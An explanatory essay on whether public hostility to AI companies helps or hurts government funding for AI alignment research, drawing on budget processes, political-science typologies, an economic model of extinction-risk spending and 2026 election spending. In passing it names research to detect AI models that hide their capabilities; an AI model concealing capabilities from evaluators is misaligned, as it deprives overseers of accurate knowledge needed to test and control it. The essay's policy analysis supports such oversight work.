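# Public funding for AI alignment research when AI companies are unpopular

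## What public money for AI safety buys and who decides it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on finding out when they don't. Safety science includes both alignment research and the study of how to measure and test AI systems for danger. AI companies do a good deal of this work. Governments also pay for some of it, through grants and computing power for researchers and through state bodies that test AI models.

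Surveys find that the public distrusts AI companies, but it is not obvious how that affects government spending on safety. Voters who don't trust companies to test their own products have a reason to want someone else to do it, which requires funding. But they may also see "money for AI research" as a handout to an industry they dislike, and hold it against politicians who vote for it. Some may never hear of these budgets, in which case their feelings about the companies hardly matter. Others may agree that the work is needed but object to paying for it through their taxes when the companies could pay instead.

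### Three kinds of spending

An alignment grant pays a university group, a non-profit or a single researcher to work on a problem such as detecting when a model is hiding what it can do. The researchers benefit first. If the work succeeds, everyone who uses AI or is affected by it benefits too, including the AI companies, which get the method without paying for it.

Public compute is computing power that the state pays for or arranges for researchers outside the large companies. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which also gives researchers data and models. Experiments on large models need many chips, and universities have few. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia’s Role in Public Sector AI*, noted that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 Nvidia H100s, then the best AI chip, in the same week that Meta announced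 a purchase of 350,000. Academics with any access to such chips typically had between one and eight. Public compute benefits university scientists and the firms that sell chips and cloud time. It is not reserved for safety work, however, so a dollar spent on it funds much less than a dollar of safety research.

A government evaluator is a state body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The American one, part of the standards agency NIST, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, then CAISI, and has been CAISSI since autumn 2026. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The public gets a check by people who make no money from selling the model. The companies get free expert testing and perhaps a clean result to show customers.

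### Why companies spend too little on safety science

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily exclude people who haven't paid. Published safety research fits this definition closely. Suppose a company spends $50 million on a better way to detect deception in AI models. If it publishes the method, every rival can use it for free. If it keeps the method secret, rivals' models stay as dangerous as before, and a disaster caused by one of them would also harm the company's own staff and customers. Either way, the company bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit, so it will tend to spend less than would be worthwhile for society as a whole.

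In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) argues that AI companies' decisions have huge externalities, or effects on people who have no part in those decisions, and that without intervention the result is almost certainly inefficient. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he described the race between the companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that slowing down won't change what happens and that it may be more careful than its competitors, so it should stay in the race.

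Some safety results also reduce sales for the company that finds them. If a company discovers that its new model can help a novice make a pathogen, it has a reason to delay the launch or cut back the product, while a competitor that didn't test for this can launch on time.

There is a limit to all this, because safer products also sell. Businesses do not want a model that invents figures or ignores instructions to handle their accounts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer, came largely out of alignment research and helped turn raw language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Companies therefore have a reasonable motive to fund the parts of safety science that their customers notice. That motive is much weaker for rare failures and for harm to people who are not customers,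 so public money does the most good there. A grant for work that a company would have done anyway mostly saves the company money, which is an awkward use of taxes, especially when voters dislike the company.

Governments are similarly tempted to wait for other countries to pay for safety research, because a method that makes AI safer in one country also makes it safer in others.

### Authorisations, appropriations and spending reviews

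In the United States, Congress decides most federal spending on research in two steps. An authorisation law sets up a programme and permits a sum, and a separate yearly appropriation law provides the money. The amounts often differ. Congress can authorise a large programme and then appropriate little or nothing for it, and it can also fund an office that has no authorising law of its own. A bill described as providing billions for AI research may therefore only authorise the spending. When Congress has not passed appropriations by the start of the financial year on 1 October, it usually passes a stopgap law that holds agencies near last year's level, which protects small existing programmes but delays new ones.

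Weingast (1981), in *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation*, described how members of Congress use these powers. Members mostly choose committees whose business matters to their own districts. The committees then steer agencies less through public hearings than through quieter means, such as budgets, control over staff numbers, bans on particular spending, and earmarks, which order an agency to spend a sum on a named purpose. According to Weingast, agencies do best at budget time when they serve a group that committee members care about. This is a problem for a government evaluator because the companies it tests have offices in Washington, while the general public it protects does not. Klyman and colleagues count the big technology companies among the most active and best-funded lobbyists there. An evaluator that relies on those companies to defend its budget risks capture, in which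 a public body serves the industry it is meant to oversee.

In Britain, the Treasury holds a spending review every few years and sets each department's budget for several years ahead. Ministers then divide the money among their department's bodies. Parliament votes on the totals every year but in practice does not change them. A burst of public anger therefore has fewer chances to affect funding than in the American system, where somebody must win the money again each year. A British minister can often fund alignment research without persuading Parliament, and a later minister can end the funding the same way.

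### Who gains, who pays and what politics follows

The political scientist James Q. Wilson suggested guessing what kind of fight a policy will start by asking whether its benefits go to a few or to many, and whether its costs fall on a few or on many. He introduced this method in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* (1973), according to Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson*. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) gives Wilson's own examples. A fee on a single industry is a concentrated cost, and a general tax is a dispersed one. A subsidy for one product is a concentrated benefit, and social security is a dispersed one. The two questions give four combinations, shown here with an AI example of each.

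| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: whether AI companies must pay publishers for the text they train on | Entrepreneurial politics: a levy on AI companies to pay for safety testing |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: a state contract with a cloud company for public compute | Majoritarian politics: alignment grants out of general taxation |

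A levy is a compulsory charge on the companies of one industry, spent on a stated purpose. It hurts a handful of firms that can afford lobbyists and helps millions of people who will barely notice, so it needs a politician willing to stir those people up (the "entrepreneur" in what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics). Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) gives closing tax loopholes as an example. Gustavsson, following Wilson, says that such campaigns usually focus on an evil, "personified if possible in a corporation, industry or victim". Their sponsors have little reason to compromise, because a compromise would spoil the moral appeal.

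Technology Liberation Front (2010) quotes Wilson's later definition of client politics, in which most of the benefits go to "some single, reasonably small interest" and a large number of people, such as all taxpayers, bear the cost. The winners prefer that nobody pays attention. In interest-group politics, both sides have organised and keep renegotiating in public and in the courts. In majoritarian politics, there may be no organised group on either side, and Gustavsson sees no reason other than ideology for an issue to arise.

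If this is roughly right, hostility to AI companies should help some kinds of funding far more than others. A levy comes with a villain, and the villain pays. Alignment grants from general taxes have no villain in them, and nobody loses enough to make a noise in either direction. (The researchers who receive the grants are a small interest too, so the grants lean a little towards the client cell, but universities lobby for many things and alignment is a minor one.)

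Wilson's categories concern what people perceive, so public feeling about the companies could do damage by changing how voters classify a policy. A voter who sees CAISI as a check on the companies will put it among the policies that benefit everyone, while one who sees it as free testing for rich firms will class it as client politics, along with subsidies.

Political scientists have objected to the scheme. A Princeton teaching chapter, *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, drops the test of concentrated and dispersed costs, arguing that costs fall where politics puts them, since whoever writes the bill can move them. It looks instead at which side has organised, and adds that politicians may still serve an unorganised public if they expect it to become angry and to know whom to blame at the next election. That condition is hard to meet for a budget line most voters have never heard of. Gustavsson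 objects that Wilson never settled the starting point for measuring gains and losses. For example, a cut in a data-centre tax break is a loss to the industry if the starting point is last year, but not if it is a world without the tax break.

Wilson also distinguished new policies from changes to existing ones. He thought that large new powers need a shift in opinion or a dramatic event, which organised groups can seldom bring about alone, and that later revisions depend more on who stands to gain or lose. On this view, public hostility might help create an evaluator or a levy but then have little effect on yearly funding.

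### How much spending would be justified

Jones has tried to estimate how much a government ought to spend. He starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on a life when they weigh the cost of a safety rule. At that value, a person who faces a 1% risk of death should be willing to give up $100,000 (1% of $10 million) to eliminate it. That is more than a year of American GDP per head, which he puts at about $85,000. If the risk falls within the next two decades and people spread the payment over that period, it comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity during Covid-19, a disease with a mortality of around 0.3%.

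The $100,000 buys the removal of the whole risk, and money may not be able to do that. Jones therefore builds a model in which one representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The best division satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × [β V / (u′(c) c)]

where

- s is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk, so the left side compares that spending with all other consumption;
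- η measures how well the money works, as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%;
- δ(x) is the risk of extinction that remains when each person spends x;
- V is the wellbeing a survivor can expect over the rest of life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future;
- c is consumption today, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar of it.

The whole bracket is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of current consumption. If that life is valued at $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, the bracket is about 180. Jones uses a low value of 0.01 for η and a risk of 1%, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

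Jones's estimate of how much to spend depends on how far spending is assumed to reduce the risk. In his main case, half of the 1% risk remains however much is spent, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, bringing the risk down to 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values, letting the initial risk vary between zero and 2% and placing no weight on future generations. The best share was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them, and the average was 8.1%. The best share was zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or the money did too little to reduce it. Hardly any runs fell in between, so the 1% in Jones's headline finding is a threshold that most runs exceed by a wide margin, not a typical result.

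US GDP was $33.0 trillion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, which copies the official series. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has since revised growth up slightly in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which barely changes the level. One per cent of GDP is about $330 billion a year.

The main case appears to have a units problem, because the formula compares ten years of risk reduction with one year of lost consumption. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75% is worth $25,000 a person, but the year's GDP that pays for the cut costs $85,000 a person. The model's recommended spending is nevertheless more than a year and a half of GDP over the decade. Counting all ten years of lost consumption would reduce the recommended spending to zero in many more of the simulations.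 The simpler figure of 5% a year still holds, but only as the most it would be worth paying to remove a 1% risk completely.

Jones's model covers every way of reducing the risk, whoever pays, so the $330 billion is not a target for public research budgets. In slides from August 2025, Jones lists slowing AI down and concentrating on narrow systems, for instance in medicine, alongside safety research, and he asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund the research. The 4% of GDP lost to Covid-19 was mostly output that people went without, not money that a legislature appropriated. No one has measured how effectively spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove between zero and 99% of the reducible risk, with every value in that range equally likely. This is a reasonable way to represent uncertainty, but it is poor evidence for any particular programme.

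A cruder test may be more useful for budgets of the present size. At Jones's value of a life, CAISI's $10 million is worth spending if it saves one American life on average. For a danger that threatens all 340 million Americans, that means lowering its probability by about three in a billion. Nobody can measure a change that small. People who think safety research is useless or speeds up dangerous AI will still put the benefit at zero or below, but most others should find the test easy to meet.

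## The case that hostility to AI companies helps

Congress may not fund a worthwhile programme if no member gains by voting for it. One view is that public hostility to AI companies gives members a reason to vote for alignment funding, because voters who distrust the companies' own checks want a public one. Hostility also makes the companies embarrassing allies for politicians, so the companies are less able to block spending they dislike.

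### Who asks for rules and who asks for money

There is good evidence that people want an outside check on AI companies. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, surveyed likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and found that they preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Public Citizen, a consumer group, collects dozens of similar polls in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) and concludes that lawmakers who side with the industry are "on the wrong side of public opinion".

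Politicians who campaign against the companies talk in a similar way. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, told Weigel (2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*) that the industry's donors "sound terrified that I will stand up to them". Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said people want AI "but they want to be protected from abuse".

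All of this evidence is about rules. Neither the AI Policy Institute nor Public Citizen reports a poll question about paying for a government evaluator. The closest is a 2023 poll in Public Citizen's collection about a federal agency to regulate AI.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that lobbies on technology policy, urged Congress in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) to fund NIST fully so that the agency could evaluate the most advanced models. A coalition letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) supported NIST's request for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. The House later passed a 2026 spending bill with up to $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said that "budgets are a statement of priorities" and named American leadership on AI as the priority (MacKenzie, *Minibus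 Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*).

Carson also co-founded Public First, a campaign network that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. In that role he cites "significant public concern about AI", as Urwin quotes him in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, whereas he argues for funding on the grounds of national leadership. The Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) also appealed to national leadership, in a letter that called CAISI's experts "a trusted resource" for leading American AI companies and praised the centre's work comparing Chinese models with American ones.

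This doesn't refute the position. A member of Congress may vote for testing because constituents are worried and still present the vote as a way to beat China. But the people who lobby for these budgets seem to think they have better arguments than distrust of the companies.

### Why people who distrust the state still want more of it

Many Americans distrust both the government and the companies, so it isn't obvious why they would want the government to supervise the companies. *Regulation and Distrust*, a 2010 paper by the economists Aghion, Algan and colleagues, presents a model that explains how this can be rational.

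1. Each person grows up either civic or uncivic, depending on what the family teaches. The share who are civic is α.
2. Each person can then start a business. Its output, y, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An uncivic owner also does harm worth e to everyone else, for example by polluting or selling dangerous goods, and e is greater than 1, so the harm always exceeds the output. A civic owner does no harm and earns a very small bonus, ε.
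3. Before any business opens, the public votes on whether officials should control who may open one.
4. The officials come from the same population, so the same share of them is uncivic, and they can't tell which owners are harmful. A civic official turns everyone away. An uncivic official sells permission for a bribe of 1/2, the price that brings in the most money. Civic owners refuse to pay, while uncivic owners pay if their output is worth more than the bribe.

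The total value of business to society is then

without control: 1/2 + αε − (1 − α)e

with control: ½(1 − α)² × (3/4 − e)

The square appears because, under control, a business opens only when an uncivic owner meets an uncivic official.

Suppose the harm e is 2, ε is small enough to ignore, and everyone is uncivic. Without control, society loses 1.5. With control by officials who all take bribes, it loses only 0.625, because half of the harmful businesses can't afford the bribe and never open. Voters therefore choose control even though they know every official is corrupt. They would like even more control, since a complete ban would reduce the loss to zero. Aghion and colleagues write, "Government is bad, but business is worse." With the same e and ε, the public votes for control whenever more than about 27% of people are uncivic.

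The model has two stable outcomes because the vote also affects how families raise their children. Where entry is free, civic people do slightly better, by ε, so families raise civic children and nobody sees a need for control. Where officials control entry, uncivic people do better by 3/8 × (1 − α), since they can collect bribes and are willing to pay them. Families then raise uncivic children, and the public keeps wanting control. A country therefore stays free and trusting if it starts with enough trust, and otherwise stays regulated and corrupt.

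Little of this second result carries over to AI, because it depends on bribery and on changes between generations. The comparison voters make does carry over, though. A voter can want a government evaluator without admiring it, as long as they think the companies' own checks are worse.

### The evidence from 57 countries

Aghion and colleagues measured distrust using the World Values Survey question on whether "most people can be trusted". Across up to 57 countries, distrust accounts for about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business legally (on a logarithmic scale). Distrust of companies is also associated with more steps, after adjusting for income, education and population. They estimate that a country where the share of people with no confidence at all in major companies is 10 percentage points higher has about 16% more steps. The link with rigid employment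 law is weaker, and among poor countries the correlation between distrust and regulation disappears.

The correlation could arise without public demand, for instance if bad governments cause both heavy regulation and distrust, so it helps to look at what people say they want. About 92% of Russians and 78% of Spaniards thought the government should control wages by law, compared with less than half of people in the Nordic and English-speaking countries. Support for wage control was higher in countries where people trusted each other less. The most useful comparison is between people in the same country, because they live under the same government. Among them, those who distrusted others were also more likely to think competition harmful and to want the government to take more responsibility. People who distrusted private companies also disliked competition more.

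Aghion and colleagues consider this finding consistent with distrust causing the demand for regulation, but not proof of it, because they could not find an outside factor that affects trust without also affecting regulation directly. The finding is also about trust in general. People in the United States, a fairly trusting country by the study's measure, may intensely dislike one industry without wanting more state control of anything else.

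### Industry support as a liability

A company's influence in Washington depends partly on how much it can help or hurt politicians. If voters dislike the company, its money helps less and its attacks may even help the target. Bores was far from the front of a crowded race for Congress when Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by AI investors and executives, named him its first target in November 2025. Weigel thinks the attack boosted his campaign.

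Leading the Future had copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. (Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates' campaigns.) Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and he lost. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that the method worked for crypto because most voters weren't paying attention, and that it fails for AI because Americans are starting to care intensely. This fits the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's view that business does best on issues that get little attention from voters.

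The midterm elections of November 2026 are the best test so far. AI developers, executives and investors had given political groups more than $180 million by September, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

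The industry funded both sides. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its non-profit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Union members and AI safety researchers back a newer super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

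The table shows some of the main contests. The first two rows use Stan's figures, and the rest come from a list in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* by White (2026), who runs a tracker of the spending.

| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
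| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates: $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, Republican, in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, Republican | Evans lost |
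| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, Republican, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Republican, in his primary | Ricketts won |

(White has a lower figure for South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million.)

These results are weak evidence about the industry's unpopularity, although they look bad for Leading the Future. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", but in a year when Democrats also took Senate seats in Iowa and Kansas, she might well have lost without the nickname.

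Bores's defeat is also hard to interpret, because Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, as Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Her total for the race is higher than Stan's because she counts more of the pro-safety groups. On election night Lasher told both companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you", and he later promised much the same AI regulation as Bores. Still, a state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill will have noticed that the last legislator to sponsor one drew $8 million of opposition and lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians.

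The donors' behavior is more informative than the election results. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaigns often prefer safe seats, where a small sum can earn a winner's gratitude. But by White's figures in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), the crypto groups that served as the model put about $72 million of their $170 million, or 42%, into four competitive general-election races. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank, so it could have spent more. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

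Some donors seem to have reached a similar conclusion. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

So the industry probably lost some of its power to frighten politicians. That would help safety budgets if the industry had been trying to block them, but there is little sign that it was trying to block CAISI's. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced a letter asking Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full. Its more than 80 signatories included companies, and a software trade association helped organise it. AI companies also signed ARI's later letter, according to MacKenzie. Leading the Future objects to state laws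 and strict regulation, and a testing office with no power to stop a product poses little threat to its donors. A weaker industry lobby should therefore matter more for binding rules and a levy, which the companies have good reason to fight, than for grants or CAISI's present budget.

### Rules need testers

A rule costs the treasury very little, because Congress can order companies to test their models and publish the results, and the companies bear nearly all of the expense. Taxpayers bear the full cost of a research grant, so someone who wants a crackdown on AI may consistently want no new spending. The work of Aghion and colleagues is little help on this point, since the regulation they measured consists of permits and employment rules, and their model has no public budget. The officials in the model do their regulatory work at night, after their ordinary jobs, and their only income from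 it is bribes.

Advocates reply that enforcing rules on AI requires people who can test the models. If a law forbids the release of any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, somebody must find out whether a particular model could. The company can run the test itself, but the law was passed because people distrusted the company. In an April letter asking the House to fund CAISI, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies called technical standards and test methods "prerequisites for an effective federal AI governance framework".

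The model gives this reply some indirect support. Its officials can't tell harmful businesses from harmless ones, so honest officials have to turn them all away. Suppose half of all owners are civic and the harm is again 2. Society loses 0.5 without control and about 0.16 with it, while a complete ban reduces the loss to zero. If honest officials could identify the harmless businesses and admit only those, society would gain 0.25. A distrustful public that still wants to use the product therefore has reason to pay for officials to have that ability. This may describe the American public fairly well, since the AI Policy Institute found that voters preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by three to one.

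The reply works best for government evaluators. It also applies to a good part of safety science, because researchers have to develop the tests that evaluators use. For example, nobody can certify that a model isn't hiding its capabilities until researchers have found a way to detect this. The reply is weaker for research on making models behave well, because a government can set the standard and leave the companies to work out how to meet it. A law could also make the companies pay for the testing, in which case public anger would lead to testers that taxpayers don't fund.

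Even a law that creates a testing body may not fund it. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, opens with a title on standards, testing and evaluations that begins with CAISI. Another House bill, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would require NIST to set up CAISI, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". With that wording, Congress could respond to angry voters by making CAISI permanent in law and still leave its budget to the appropriations committees every year.

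## The case that hostility hurts

Voters' anger at AI companies may hurt CAISI's budget, not just fail to increase it. Some people who want governments to spend more on AI safety think that hostility to the companies will make that spending harder to secure, and that safety advocates shouldn't rely on it.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, made the fullest version of this argument in September 2025 in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a reply to advocates who had won little in Washington and wanted to build a popular movement instead. Leicht thinks the public already tends to agree with these advocates. He credits public opinion with the defeat of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to strike out. But he objects to organising that support. He argues that few people will join a movement because of technical arguments about losing control of AI, so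 the organisers would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, inequality, the environment or big technology companies in general. Those people would bring their own demands and soon take over the movement.

He adds that what counts as useful AI policy changes too fast for a movement to follow. Campaigners organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be asking for something unworkable, and members tend to treat a change of demand as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can measure a fall in extinction risk that way.

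This second worry matters less for research funding than for rules. A demand to fund alignment research doesn't go out of date, because grantmakers can change the topics every year. But it is a dull cause for a protest. Leicht thinks even transparency rules and whistleblower protections are too small to rally a movement.

Other people in the field disagree with him. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, argues that reformers should work with the populist movement because it is happening regardless. If so, staying away leaves the movement to someone else. The Substack essay *Artificial Debates* expects an opportunistic political force with radical aims to take it up, which could be a reason either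 to get involved early or to stay away.

Anger at AI companies could hurt a safety budget in four ways. It could make the budget look like a gift to the industry, take up politicians' time, draw attention to other problems, and spread to the government itself.

### When AI money looks like help for the industry

A voter who dislikes AI companies may well assume that the $55 million the House approved for NIST's AI work would go to those companies. The details might not reassure that voter, because AI companies had asked Congress to fund the work.

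Legislators have a related reason to keep away. Leicht's mid-2026 essay *The Flood* describes how campaign money from AI donors makes every race it enters a race about AI. He reports that congressional leaders have been encouraging members not to take any stand on AI, and that some candidates refuse to discuss it. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that AI has become a topic to avoid, but Leicht names no members, and what they fear is campaign spending. A member who won't make a speech about AI may still vote for a spending bill that includes money for NIST.

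Safety researchers can also suffer from association with the industry's angriest opponents. Leicht cites research on environmental protest suggesting that radical groups help moderate ones as long as people can tell them apart. He doubts they could here, because protesters and policy organisations might share funders. The risk became more serious in April 2026. According to Jasmine Sun's *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), a man threw a Molotov cocktail into Sam Altman's home that month, and two other people shot at his door days later. Sun notes that most prominent people in AI safety, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attacks.

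Advocates can weaken the first kind of association by saying who pays and who receives the money. "Money for AI research" sounds like a subsidy, but "money for state universities to find out whether AI models hide dangerous abilities" doesn't. Congress could also bar AI companies from receiving the money. This should work well for alignment grants. It is harder with CAISI, since the companies do get free testing, and hardest with public compute, where much of the money goes to cloud and chip firms whatever the programme is called.

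### Bans compete with research for political time

People who are angry at AI companies usually want to stop something, such as a chatbot that talks to children or a data centre near their homes. Congress passes few laws, and the groups that lobby for AI safety are small, so working on a ban can leave less time to secure funding for alignment research.

Leicht's best example is the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in mid-2026. As Leicht describes it, the draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law, and strengthened and funded CAISI. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it outright. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had lobbied for NIST's AI budget, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked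 the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings. The advertisements left out what the draft would do for safety.

The groups had made allies in the earlier fight over the moratorium, including unions, child-safety campaigners and right-wing populists. Leicht thinks most of these allies would never give up state laws in return for narrow AI safety measures. So the coalition that anger made possible helped oppose a bill that included money for a government evaluator.

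Leicht liked the draft, but he admits that it would probably have failed anyway and that opposing it was a reasonable bet. The groups expected a better deal later, once voters paid more attention to AI. Existing state laws may also protect people better than a larger CAISI would. The episode shows that some advocates rank funding below other goals, which is a weaker claim than that anger deprived CAISI of funding.

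The yearly appropriations bills also limit the damage, because committees have to write them even when Congress is arguing about chatbots. The House approved NIST's AI money without settling the larger disputes about AI. Lawsuits mostly take up the courts' time rather than Congress's. Competition for time is a bigger problem for an authorisation, such as a law to make CAISI permanent, because it has to pass as its own bill or be added to another.

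### What people are angry about

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night. His main worry about AI is losing his job. Alignment research wouldn't help him, because a driving system that did exactly what its owners intended would replace him more easily.

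In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults, the most common view of AI's effect on the economy, household utility costs and mental health was negative, the Miami Herald reported. If voters want help with their electricity bills, a politician gains little by funding alignment research.

The best evidence on which worries would move people to act comes from a message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to find out what would lead people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each person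 answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk came last. In the detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the description in the paper's abstract of it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is slightly too strong.

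The method forces people to choose, which is useful because people asked about one worry at a time tend to call everything important. But it only ranks the messages, so existential risk could move people a good deal and still come last if the other themes moved them more. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could change its score substantially. One line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score, which averaged about zero without it. The respondents chose between slogans and didn't have to sign or send anything, and none of the six themes was public spending on research.

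The test is also more than a year old, and AI has changed a lot since. In the October 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a September Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. These results are compatible with the message test. Trippenbach and colleagues note that around 60% of people already told pollsters in 2025 that they worried about losing control of AI. People can sincerely have this worry and still be more likely to call their representative about their children.

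The mismatch is smaller for government evaluators than for alignment grants, because evaluators test whether models could help someone build a weapon. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and a testing budget could benefit from their support.

Trippenbach and colleagues still want safety advocates to campaign to the public, starting with AI's effects on jobs and children, because anger about these can push AI up the legislative agenda. Worldwide searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the main AI safety events of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, amid news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The researchers warn that search data is volatile. Once legislators have to respond to a case like the teenager's, they may adopt safety tests before release, independent audits, liability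 for harm and transparency rules, all of which would also help against larger dangers. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

They admit that it could fail if legislators stop at parental controls or age limits, which would "pacify public concern without building institutional capacity". Even the successful version consists mostly of duties for companies and could become law without any new money for alignment research.

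Leicht starts from the opposite position but recommends a similar tactic. He would rather see several narrow organisations, each speaking for a real group such as artists or workers, than one broad safety movement. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material.

### Distrust of companies and distrust of government

People who resent AI companies often resent other powerful institutions too. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the public sees AI as part of a system that is making life harder and less secure. Sun calls the more hostile version of this view AI populism. In a passage quoted in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, she defines it as seeing AI as "an elite political project to be resisted".

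AI safety researchers may look like part of that elite. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on non-profits and grants to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The people they supported went on to jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. People who see AI as a billionaires' project may see safety research the same way.

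*Why Trust Matters* (2005), by the political scientist Marc Hetherington, is the best-known account of how distrust of government affects spending. Drawing on decades of American surveys, Hetherington argued that trust matters most when a programme requires people to make sacrifices for others. Support for welfare and for programmes aimed at racial minorities depended heavily on trust, while support for Social Security, from which nearly everyone expects to gain, did not. People who pay for something and never see the result have to take the government's word that it works. Hetherington thought Americans had stopped believing that the government could achieve the goals of such programmes, more than they had rejected the goals themselves.

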